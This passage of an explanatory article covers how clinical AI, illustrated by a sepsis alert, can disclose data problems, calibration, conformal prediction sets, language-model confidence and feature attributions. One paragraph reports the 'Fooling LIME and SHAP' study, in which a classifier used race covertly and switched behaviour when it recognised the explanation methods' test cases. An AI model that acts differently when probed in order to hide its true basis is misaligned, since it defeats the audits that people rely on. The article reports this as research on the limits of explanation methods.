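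ONC has now abolished the requirement in a final rule that takes effect on 28 December 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also ends federal audits of how developers monitor drift, the loss of accuracy as patients and medical practice change. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it removed only 14.

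One of ONC's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" while caring for patients. Most public commenters opposed the change, and some replied that the real readers were the hospital teams who buy software and check its safety. Both points are probably right. A doctor with ten minutes doesn't need to know who funded a model, but a purchasing committee does, especially if the funder gains from certain recommendations. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and to ask for them again at every update.

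### What happened when operators saw more

The main experiment on the army's model tested whether extra information helps people or just slows them down. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants direct a simulated group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended a preferred plan and a backup. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, one with Level 1 information, one with Levels 1 and 2, and one with all three levels.

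The preferred plan was wrong in three of the eight missions in each block because the software had not taken into account information such as the commander's intentions. Someone who always accepted the plan would have been right 62.5% of the time. As transparency rose, participants made better choices, trusted the software more and found it easier to use. Their response times and workload did not increase, although earlier studies had found such increases.

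The result favours disclosure, with two reservations. Each level included everything in the level below, so the experiment could not show whether forecasts would help without reasons. The participants also had their own information to compare with the software's reasoning, and an operator without that information would have been much less likely to spot the bad plans.

Later findings are broadly similar. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They found that transparency tended to improve people's situation awareness and performance without adding to their workload when they responded to a system's proposals or supervised it, but results varied with the task and the display.

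One exception is directly relevant to the lactate result. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) asked participants to guide a convoy using route advice that was right about two-thirds of the time. Some participants saw only the advice, some also saw the reason for it, and some saw the advice, the reason and the age of the underlying report. Giving the reason reduced automation bias, but adding the report's age increased it again and made performance worse.

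A likely explanation is that participants could not tell what the age implied. A six-hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog has cleared or that nobody has checked since, and a person who is unsure may fall back on the advice. A doctor who reads "Lactate nine hours old" may react the same way unless the display also shows what a new result could change.

### Detecting old, missing and unfamiliar data

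A system can disclose a problem with its data only if something detects it. Old data is the easiest problem to detect. For a blood test, the program subtracts the time the nurse drew the sample from the current time and compares the difference with a limit, perhaps four hours for lactate. But a hospital record may hold separate times for when a doctor ordered the test, when a nurse drew the blood and when the laboratory released the result, and the program may read the wrong one. If the laboratory released the result two hours after the blood was drawn, a program that counts from the release will report a nine-hour-old sample as seven hours old.

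A fixed limit also doesn't account for the patient's condition. A nine-hour-old lactate may be good enough for a stable patient, while a two-hour-old one may be useless if the patient's blood pressure has just collapsed. The program can check whether a new result would matter by rerunning the model with a range of plausible lactate values and the other inputs unchanged. If the resulting risk ranges from 15% to 55%, it crosses the 20% alert threshold, so the old result deserves a prominent warning. If the risk stays between 35% and 45%, the lactate's age can go in the details. The method is approximate, because a patient whose lactate has doubled will probably have other new signs too.

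Many models cannot run with missing inputs, so developers have the software fill each gap with an average or the last known value. A check for missing inputs has to run before this step, because afterwards the record looks complete, and it has to label each value that the software supplies. It may still miss a zero or a 999 that somebody typed to get past a compulsory field.

Missing data are also informative. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in Electronic Health Record Data Due to Processes Within the Healthcare System*, studied 272 laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of them, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later, regardless of the result. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when a patient worries them. A model trained on such records may therefore give a patient a low risk score partly because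 no doctor was worried enough to order one, and a doctor who finds that score reassuring is relying partly on colleagues' lack of concern.

Cases unlike the training data are the hardest to recognise. The simplest check compares each input with the range in the training data, which would catch a twelve-year-old in a model for adults. It misses patients whose individual readings are ordinary but whose combination is rare. For those, developers can use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a patient is from the average while allowing for the way inputs rise and fall together. With two inputs, the squared distance is

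d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the patient's readings in standard deviations above or below average, and r is the correlation between the two inputs. Suppose the upper and lower blood pressure readings have a correlation of 0.8. A patient with both readings 1.5 standard deviations above average has a squared distance of 2.5. A patient whose upper reading is 1.5 above and whose lower reading is 1.5 below has a squared distance of 22.5, although neither reading is remarkable alone. If the training data follow a bell curve, about 1% of patients exceed 9.2, so a limit set there would flag only the second patient.

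This check finds unusual patients, not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. Very sick people have unusual readings, so the warning may appear most often when the doctor most needs the score. Even with a 1% limit, a system that scores 40 patients every hour would raise about ten warnings a day, many of them for the same few people.

Images have no short list of readings to compare, and more elaborate detectors can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than photographs like those they were trained on.

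These detectors miss unrecorded facts, such as the seizure. They also miss changes in what the same readings mean, for instance because the ward now gives antibiotics earlier. Staff discover such changes only by comparing predictions with patients' outcomes. The absence of a warning therefore means only that the record passed certain checks, and a display should not show it as a green tick or the words "data reliable".

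### The sepsis display

The guidance from the FDA advises developers to put the most decision-relevant information first and make more detail available as appropriate. On the ward that gives three places for information: the alert, a panel that opens on request, and the documentation. The alert could read:

> **The patient's sepsis risk is 40%**, compared with a ward average of 10% and an alert threshold of 20%. **The lactate test is 9 hours old and should be repeated now**, though treatment should come first if the result will be slow. A new result could put the risk anywhere from 15% to 55%. Besides lactate, the main reasons for the score are a breathing rate of 26 and blood pressure of 98/54. The score does not include how the patient looks.

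A doctor who wants more could open the panel:

> This recommendation used a lactate of 3.4, drawn at 01:10, and four readings from 10:05: breathing rate 26, blood pressure 98/54, heart rate 112 and temperature 37.1. The white cell count was missing, so the system used an average value. The system is designed for adults on general wards and has not been tested in intensive care, maternity or children. It is less accurate in patients with chronic liver disease, but none is recorded for this patient. It cannot assess recent seizures, whether treatment would help, or the patient's wishes.

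The documentation covers what the hospital needs to know before it buys or updates the system: where the training data came from, how the model performed in tests and for which groups, who paid for it and who maintains it. Doctors should learn the main points in training. They need a dialogue with the system for follow-up questions that the panel can't cover.

An item should appear in the alert if it applies to the patient and in the panel if it does not. If the record showed liver disease, that warning would move to the alert and might displace the breathing rate. If the lactate result were only twenty minutes old, its age would move to the panel. A missing white cell count would move to the alert if a plausible value could carry the risk across the threshold. The alert stays short because most limitations do not affect most patients. Writing the rules for moving each item is harder than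 listing everything, which is probably why so many products list everything.

### Overload, boilerplate and explanations for engineers

When hospital software warns too often, clinicians start to ignore the warnings. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those decisions were sensible, because the alert did not apply to the patient. But a doctor who dismisses twenty irrelevant warnings gets into the habit of dismissing them, and is more likely to dismiss the next one. If half the ward's lactate results are more than four hours old and the system adds a note to each of them, clinicians will soon stop noticing the notes.

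Short boilerplate causes the same problem. "This score may be inaccurate in some patients" is true of every medical test, and a doctor can do nothing with it. "Less accurate in chronic liver disease" gives the doctor something to check. The AI experts Mingels interviewed complained that developers often fill in the limitations section of existing forms too vaguely. They added that developers have trouble writing it alone because, without clinical training, they cannot easily tell which limitations are dangerous.

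Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested whether a written policy would help. They ran two experiments with 194 students on a graduate software course, 63% of whom had internship, research or work experience in data science. The students had to explain an imaginary device that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 using a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender. Nurses or volunteers would use it at mobile clinics or in people's homes. Each student spent about eight hours writing a general account of the product and an explanation of an individual result.

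In the first experiment, 124 students received one of six versions of a policy on explanations. Some versions were a single sentence and others a detailed list of requirements. They also gave different purposes for the policy, or none. The wording made little difference. Most students wrote what came naturally to them, such as accuracy figures, and ignored much of the rest. In the second experiment, the course staff graded 70 students on whether they had followed the detailed version. Compliance rose for almost every requirement, but only 20% reported the personal data behind a result and 47% told users how to report misuse or harm.

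The quality of the explanations barely improved. The researchers judged that 88% of the solutions would make sense only to someone who knew machine learning. Almost half of the explanations of individual results highlighted parts of the eye image without describing what those parts meant. One student printed the numerical scores for the top row of pixels. Only four of the individual explanations met the policy's eighth-grade reading level. The one clear benefit of grading was that more students connected the explanation to how people would use the device, because the rubric made them write about harms and how to report them.

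One of the better explanations told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition, described what was happening in the eye, and advised them to see a specialist urgently. The clinicians the researchers had spoken to wanted less information than even the good explanations contained. A handout that followed the norms of clinical communication would give the result, the data used, the next step and a number to call.

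These students had no instruction in eye disease and probably knew no clinicians they could ask, and the researchers judged the explanations themselves instead of testing them on nurses and patients. A medical device company should do better, but many teams have no specialist in explanation, and the experiments fairly represent what those teams will produce if a manager gives them a policy and a deadline.

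One way to decide what to disclose is to ask users, though they may not agree with the experts. Mingels reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024. Both groups wanted to know which patients the model had learned from, so that doctors could compare them with their own patient. Clinicians also asked how many patients there were and who had been left out, such as pregnant women or people with a body mass index over 30.

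They were less comfortable with the usual measure of performance, the area under the curve. It runs from 0.5 for a model that ranks patients no better than chance to 1 for a model that ranks every sick patient above every well one. One clinician said that a model scoring 0.88 could still strike the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for a particular question. Another could work out what such figures meant but not whether they were good. The experts also wanted to show doctors an uncertainty band to help them recognise borderline cases.

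Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed the interviews and found a broader difference. Clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their normal work, while AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians came from specialist centres, had agreed to talk about AI, and were not making real decisions when interviewed, so the interviews are better evidence of what such clinicians ask for than of what would help them at the bedside. Still, the interviews suggest why "repeat it now" is worth including in the alert.

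The two groups also disagreed about whether the software should block predictions for patients outside its scope. Some AI experts wanted it to. Clinicians were divided, and one argued that the doctor should decide, because a 72-year-old can be healthier than a patient in their sixties. The point about health is sound, but it does not show that the model works at 72 if its developers tested it only up to 70. A hospital could reasonably allow the score, with a warning, for patients just beyond the tested range, whom a doctor can still meaningfully compare with patients inside it.

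## How to state confidence

The sepsis alert gives a 40% risk, and the hospital can check whether about 40 of every 100 patients given that figure turn out to have sepsis. A system is calibrated when its probabilities match outcomes in this way. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain why calibration helps people who weigh errors differently. Two doctors can use the same calibrated figure even if one wants to treat at 15% because a missed case is so dangerous and the other waits for 30% because the patient tolerates antibiotics badly.

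### Checking the 40%

Suppose the hospital looks back at 200 alerts that showed a risk of about 40% and finds that 52 of the patients (26%) had sepsis. The system overstated the risk by about 14 percentage points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the margin of error with 200 patients is about six points. With only 20 patients it would be about 19 points, and the hospital could not tell whether anything was wrong.

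Repeating the count for other scores produces a reliability diagram. It plots the stated risk along the bottom and the observed rate up the side, so a calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the system is overconfident. These are invented figures for 2,000 patients on the ward:

| Average stated risk | Patients | Patients with sepsis | Observed rate | Gap |
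|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1,400 | 56 | 4% | 0 points |
| 18% | 300 | 36 | 12% | 6 points |
| 40% | 200 | 52 | 26% | 14 points |
| 70% | 100 | 56 | 56% | 14 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |statedₘ − observedₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in group m and N is the total. For the ward, the sum is 0.70 × 0 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.10 × 14 + 0.05 × 14, or 3 points. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure, but it is low mainly because most patients are at low risk and the system scores them correctly. For the patients with the highest scores, the error is 14 points. ECE also ignores the direction of each gap, so a system that exaggerates risk can have the same ECE as one that understates it. A buyer should ask for the whole diagram, with the number of patients behind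 each point.

Developers can usually correct this kind of error without retraining the model by fitting a second, simple formula to past cases. The formula converts each stated risk to the observed rate, so 40% becomes 26%. The screen could then read "26%: of 200 past patients with this score, 52 had sepsis", so the doctor can see where the number came from.

The correction also affects the alert threshold. Linear interpolation between the two middle rows of the table gives a true risk of about 13% for a stated risk of 20%, so the hospital has been alerting at a lower risk than it intended. A true risk of 20% corresponds to a stated risk of 31%. This patient would still trigger an alert after the correction, but a patient with a stated risk of 25% would not.

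Some of the gap may exist because the alerts worked. If doctors responded by treating patients early, a few of those patients may never have developed sepsis, which would make the system look overconfident. The hospital can avoid this problem by first running the software without showing anyone the scores.

Figures that are accurate on average can still be wrong for particular groups. When the corrected figure is 26%, the true figure might be 35% for patients over 80 and 20% for everyone else. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that calibrate a model for many overlapping groups at once, but these need far more data.

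### Why "90% accurate" misleads

Suppose a brochure describes a different sepsis alarm as 90% accurate. It catches 90% of the patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients on a ward where 10% have sepsis, the alarm sounds for 90 of the 100 who have it and 90 of the 900 who don't, so half of its alerts are false.

A doctor who takes "90% accurate" to mean that an alert is 90% likely to be right is therefore wrong by 40 points. On a ward where only 2% of patients have sepsis, the same alarm would produce 18 true alerts and 98 false ones per 1,000 patients, so about one alert in six would be right. The doctor needs to know the chance of sepsis given an alert on this ward. A hospital cannot copy that figure from a brochure or another hospital.

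On the first ward, an alarm that never sounded would also be 90% accurate, since it would be right about all 900 patients without sepsis.

Calibration has a similar weakness. Software that gave every patient on that ward a 10% risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to treat. A buyer also has to ask about discrimination, or how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from those without. The usual measure is the area under the curve, which some clinicians in the Dutch interviews found hard to judge.

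### Uncertainty that another test would remove

Even when a 40% estimate is calibrated, the right action depends on the source of the uncertainty. If the doubt comes from the nine-hour-old lactate, the doctor should repeat the test. If every input is fresh and four in ten patients with these readings have sepsis, repeating the tests will give much the same answer, so the doctor should stop collecting data and treat, because 40% is above the 20% threshold.

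Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain. The boundary depends on who can get the knowledge, and when. If the model was trained on very few patients like the current one, its developers could collect more records and retrain it, but that would not help anyone who has to decide in the next ten minutes.

Developers can estimate how much the model's lack of data matters by training, say, ten versions of it on different samples of past patients. If the ten versions give estimates between 38% and 42% for a patient, the figure is fairly stable. If the estimates range from 15% to 70%, the records contain little information about such patients, and the doctor would do better to rely on an examination or ask a senior colleague. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models trained on one hospital's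 records all lack whatever information those records leave out.

The sepsis alert already shows the range of estimates that a new lactate result could produce. It should also indicate when no available test is likely to change the estimate, because "40%, plus or minus 20" alone would not show whether a further test might do so.

### How strongly the figure sways people

People respond to displayed confidence. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people judged loan or job applications with advice from an AI system. When the advice was right, high displayed confidence nearly tripled the odds of a correct decision, compared with low confidence. The analysis left out cases where the AI was wrong, so it shows that people followed the displayed confidence. This is dangerous if that confidence is inflated.

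*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports experiments in which only 26% of participants who worked with an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. The misuse rate, meaning how often people relied on the AI when they should not have, was 41% among participants with the overconfident AI and 28% among those with a calibrated one. A doctor who has seen perhaps a few dozen alerts and never counted the outcomes is unlikely to do much better from memory, so the hospital has to check whether the system's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

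Calibrating the numbers may not change behaviour by itself, however. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2026) gave people rain forecasts or loan predictions and found that calibration alone changed neither their trust nor how closely their actions followed the predictions. The researchers then adjusted the calibrated figures for the way people perceive probabilities. For example, if people treat a 90% chance as 80%, the software displays 90% when the true figure is 80%. With this adjustment, people's actions followed the predictions more closely, although their reported trust stayed the same.

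This would be a bad idea on a ward because the displayed figure would no longer match the outcomes. A doctor could then compare the wrong figure with the 20% threshold or pass it on to a colleague. Following the predictions more closely also doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

A single probability suits a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has sepsis. For a question with many possible answers, such as what is making the patient worse, a system can instead give a list. Conformal prediction builds lists that contain the right answer at a chosen rate, even when the model's own probabilities are badly calibrated. For example, if the hospital has a second tool that suggests diagnoses, it might accept lists that miss the right diagnosis 10% of the time.

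1. The developers set aside 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses, none of whom they used to train the model.
2. For each patient, they take the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis and subtract it from 1. A score of 0.2 means that the model favoured the right answer, and 0.95 means that it almost ruled it out.
3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and find the cutoff. Its position is (99 + 1) × 0.9, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
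4. For a new patient, the software scores every possible diagnosis in the same way and lists those at or below the cutoff, which here means any diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives 40% to sepsis, 30% to heart failure, 20% to internal bleeding and 10% to a blood clot in the lung, the list contains the first three.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the score of that patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores. It falls at or below the cutoff in 90 of those 100 ranks, so the list includes the true diagnosis 90% of the time.

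The hospital could ask for fewer misses, but as *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains, greater confidence requires longer lists. With 99 past patients and an allowed miss rate of 1%, the cutoff is the largest of the 99 scores. Below 1%, even that score is too low, and the software has to list every diagnosis it can give.

### What the 90% does not promise

The guarantee is an average over patients, so it doesn't mean that this patient's list has a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis. If one patient in nine has liver disease, the lists could contain the right diagnosis for 50% of those patients and 95% of the others, and the average would still be 90%. The guarantee also fails if the new patients differ from the 99, for instance because the hospital has opened a cancer ward.

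*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that conformal prediction does not guarantee how often a list with only one diagnosis is correct, though such lists are especially tempting to treat as settled. They are often more accurate than longer lists, but that depends on the quality of the model.

The average is also taken over every set of 99 patients that the developers might have picked, but a real hospital relies on only one set. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on images of colon tissue, with a target of 90%, in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. With only ten cases to set the cutoff, 19% of the resulting systems included the right answer in their output less than 85% of the time. With 200 cases, this shortfall disappeared. A formula in the same paper puts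 the risk for 99 cases at about 6%, which a hospital might accept if it were told.

Conformal prediction can help even when a model's probabilities are very poor. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark on screening for eye disease, the sets built from one model's raw probabilities contained the right answer at most 0.2% of the time, and conformal prediction brought that rate close to the target. It did not correct the probabilities themselves, so displaying them beside the set would still mislead users.

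The list of labels that conformal prediction produces does not necessarily match the labels experts consider plausible. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the two matched exactly for only about a third of the images.

### Do the lists help people decide?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. One group worked without help, one always saw the model's three most likely answers, and one saw a conformal set, a list whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that both contained the right answer about equally often.

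People answered more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed lists in all three tasks (p = .01, .02 and .0008), with medium-sized effects. On the emotions task, for example, accuracy was 59% with conformal sets and 55% with fixed lists. The conformal sets did not consistently save time. The model's first choice was more accurate than the people it was helping on two of the three tasks, including the emotions task, where it was right 67% of the time.

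A larger study was less favourable. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, asked 600 people to label photographs from a collection with 1,000 categories. On ordinary images, people with conformal sets did no better, and sometimes worse, than people who saw the model's top answer or top ten answers. The sets helped somewhat on images the researchers had distorted with blur, snow or frost.

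The results are compatible. Cresswell and colleagues hid the model's probabilities from everyone, so only the length of a conformal set indicated the model's uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues showed probabilities beside the top answers, and these were well calibrated on ordinary images. Their conformal sets could also contain dozens of labels. A short conformal set therefore seems most useful where a system has no trustworthy probabilities to show. A doctor can use one to check whether a dangerous condition remains possible, but must still decide among the listed conditions because they are not ranked.

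### Where a language model's confidence comes from

The sepsis model outputs a probability, but a language model outputs text, so developers have to extract a confidence figure by other means.

The most direct way to state confidence is to use token probabilities. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, developers can read the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 100%. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) describes how to turn these probabilities into 90% prediction sets for medical questions. For a short written answer, developers can ask the model whether its answer is true or false and read the probability of "true". Longer text is harder, since a correct sentence may have a low probability just because there were many other ways to phrase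 it. Some commercial products also don't show users these probabilities.

Anyone can ask a model to state its confidence as a number or in words such as "fairly sure". But the model generates this reply like any other text, so it need not match the token probabilities. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) warns of overconfidence, particularly when the prompt tells the model to act as an expert, a common instruction in professional software. Words are also ambiguous, since one doctor may read "likely" as 55% and another as 85%.

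A third method is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. If 18 of 20 answers are "sepsis", the confidence is 90%. For free text, a version called semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "raised lactate" and "high lactate" count as agreement. Repeated questioning needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires more computing, and a model that has learned a mistake may repeat it in every answer.

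*Mind the Gap* (2025) used this kind of agreement to build prediction sets for clinical questions, meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. On questions about diagnosis, three models of similar size reached 85%, 90% and 95%. A hospital would have to repeat the check for each kind of question and whenever the supplier changed the model.

Language models can be well calibrated overall and still give little warning of particular errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average area under the curve of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task, where 0.5 is chance. It also describes a case in which a well-calibrated model gets 25% of its answers wrong. To bring errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to discard more than half of its correct ones, so a doctor using it would never see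 at least 38 of the 75 correct answers in every 100.

### What readers infer from fluent text

Most people who use a language model see only its prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared three models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. The 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were trivia or multiple-choice, and many of the multiple-choice questions required specialist knowledge.

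The researchers found a calibration gap. Readers' estimates were much further from the models' real accuracy than the token probabilities were, and on the multiple-choice questions readers mostly erred by trusting the models too much. The researchers also found a discrimination gap in how well right answers could be told from wrong ones. The area under the curve was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' internal figures, but only 0.59 or 0.60 for the readers, not far above guessing. The explanations did not convey the useful information the software had about its likely errors.

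Longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them spot errors. Opening phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered that confidence, as they should. The researchers then went back to the data they had already collected and selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed, but nobody used a system that adjusted its wording live.

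Better-judged confidence did not help readers answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They could tell more often that the model was probably wrong, but they didn't know enough to find the right answer themselves. A doctor at the bedside is better placed because an examination or a blood test can settle some doubts. The models in the study, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are far behind those of 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but readers' tendency to believe longer answers may well persist.

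### Written explanations against displayed probabilities

If prose hides uncertainty, showing the probabilities instead might help people catch errors. Cohen, Feng and colleagues tested this in *The Persuasion Paradox* (2026), using visual puzzles in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. They assigned 100 university students to five groups of 20. One group had no help, and the other four saw an AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heat map or a probability for each option. Each student worked on ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four.

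When the AI was wrong, students who saw written explanations rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities. The first version of the paper presented this as strong evidence that fluent explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. It reported a highly significant difference in recovery across conditions, but gave the same test statistic for overall accuracy. The test also covered six conditions, one of which was a decision rule the researchers had computed from answers already in the data.

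The current version compares recovery across the four groups that had help from the AI, and the difference narrowly misses the usual significance threshold (H(3) = 7.59, p = .055). The paper now calls the advantage of probabilities descriptive and concludes that no single kind of support was consistently best. The gap of 21 points, or 13 versus 30 recoveries out of 80 (20 students per group, with four AI errors each), is still large enough to deserve a bigger trial.

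Another reason for caution is that the written explanations came with answers from a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from a specialised image model. The researchers chose puzzles separately for each condition to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, so the two groups saw different mistakes, some of which may have been easier to spot.

In a second experiment, 80 students answered questions from the US law school admission test. Those who read a language model's explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, against 47% for those who saw probabilities. They also recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, against 35%. Verbal explanations probably suit verbal arguments, which a reader can check line by line against the question.

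The probabilities in this experiment were also poor, because GPT-5 often gave very high figures to wrong answers. The researchers had begun the prompt by telling it that it was an expert, and had asked it to state its confidence in each option. Nobody had calibrated the probabilities in either experiment, so the results cannot settle how calibrated probabilities would compare with written explanations. A hospital that wants to display a language model's confidence should first check how often the model's "90%" answers are right.

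## How to produce an explanation that reflects what the system computed

A calibrated score of 40% means that about 40% of patients with that score have sepsis, but it doesn't show which facts about this patient produced the score. Unlike MYCIN, most current models have no rules to print, so developers have to get the reasons some other way. They can build a model with a formula short enough to read. If the model is opaque, they can change its inputs and record how the output changes. They can also ask a language model to describe its own reasons, but then somebody has to check whether the description is true.

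### Models simple enough to read

Doctors can calculate the quick SOFA score (qSOFA) at the bedside. It gives one point each for a breathing rate of 22 or more, an upper blood pressure of 100 or less, and an altered mental state. Two or more points in a patient with a suspected infection signal a high risk of a bad outcome. The patient in the sepsis example has a breathing rate of 26 and blood pressure of 98/54, which gives a score of at least two, and this arithmetic is the whole explanation of the score. But qSOFA misses many patients with sepsis, and under the 2021 international Surviving Sepsis guidelines, hospitals should not use it as their only screening tool.

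A readable model can be less crude than that. Caruana and colleagues, who described the asthma problem, built a model that adds up one curve for each input and a few more for pairs of inputs. The curve for age shows how much each age adds to the risk. On the pneumonia data, this model was slightly more accurate than a random forest, an opaque method that averages many decision trees.

These models can still mislead when two inputs carry similar information. Upper and lower blood pressure tend to rise and fall together, so training may put nearly all the weight on one of them, or give one a weight in the wrong direction and use the other to compensate. The predictions can still be accurate, but a doctor who sees a weight of zero beside the lower reading may wrongly conclude that it has no bearing on sepsis. Long formulas are also a problem, because nobody can read 200 terms in ten minutes,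 however simple each one is.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the output. The best-known version comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff among players who contribute different amounts in different combinations. For a prediction, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between this patient's risk and the average. The share of input i is

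φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and S is a group of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the risk when the inputs in S have the patient's actual values and all the others have average values. The second bracket is the change in risk when input i switches from average to actual. The fraction is the chance that exactly the inputs in S switch before i, if all the inputs switch in random order. The sum covers every S, including the empty one.

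Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the sepsis model uses only lactate and blood pressure.

| Lactate | Blood pressure | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 10% |
| Actual | Average | 25% |
| Average | Actual | 15% |
| Actual | Actual | 40% |

Two inputs can switch in only two orders, so each order has a weight of one half:

Lactate: ½ × (25 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 15) = 20 points

Blood pressure: ½ × (15 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 25) = 10 points

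The shares add up to 30 points, the whole difference between the patient's 40% and the average of 10%, which is useful because no part of the score goes unexplained. But lactate alone adds 15 points and blood pressure alone adds 5. The other 10 points arise because both readings are abnormal at once, and the formula splits those points equally between the two. A doctor who sees "lactate: 20 points" might expect the risk to fall to 20% with an average lactate, but the model would give 15%.

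Thirty inputs form more than a billion groups. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, therefore estimates the shares from a sample of groups, or uses shortcuts that are exact for certain models, such as decision trees. LIME, an earlier method by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. Because LIME alters the copies at random, two runs on the same patient can give different explanations.

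The shares also depend on the comparison patient. This patient's lactate would get a smaller share if the comparison were the average intensive-care patient, whose lactate is higher. Mixing actual and average values can also create impossible patients. If a patient's upper blood pressure is 70 and the ward's average lower reading is 75, the software will run the model on a patient whose lower reading is above the upper one. The training data included no such patient, so the model's output may mean very little.

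In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this weakness. Their classifier used only race to decide whether real criminal defendants were high-risk, but switched to a harmless input when it recognised the artificial cases that the explanation methods generate. The explanations then mostly pointed to the harmless input. A hospital's supplier is unlikely to do this on purpose, but the experiment shows that an attribution partly describes how the model treats artificial cases.

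Attribution also leaves out anything the model doesn't take as an input. If the sepsis model receives the lactate value but not the time the sample was taken, the explanation can give lactate 20 points without showing that the sample is nine hours old. The separate data checks have to supply the sample's age.

### What would have cancelled the alert

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. If the ward's average lactate is treated as normal, the third row of the table provides one. With a normal lactate and the actual blood pressure, the risk would be 15%, below the alert threshold of 20%. With average blood pressure and the actual lactate, it would be 25%, so the alert would stand. This comparison is more useful to a doctor deciding whether to repeat the lactate test than the 20 and 10 points are.

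When nobody has named an input in advance, software can search for the smallest change that works. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking for the altered case x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ × (f(x′) − target)²

The first term is the distance between the real case x and the altered one. The second penalises an altered case whose score f(x′) misses the target, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Suppose that a lactate of 1.4 gives a risk of 15%, the patient's 3.4 gives 40%, and the risk rises evenly in between. The alert would then disappear below a lactate of 1.8, and the doctor would know to check whether the new result is below that level.

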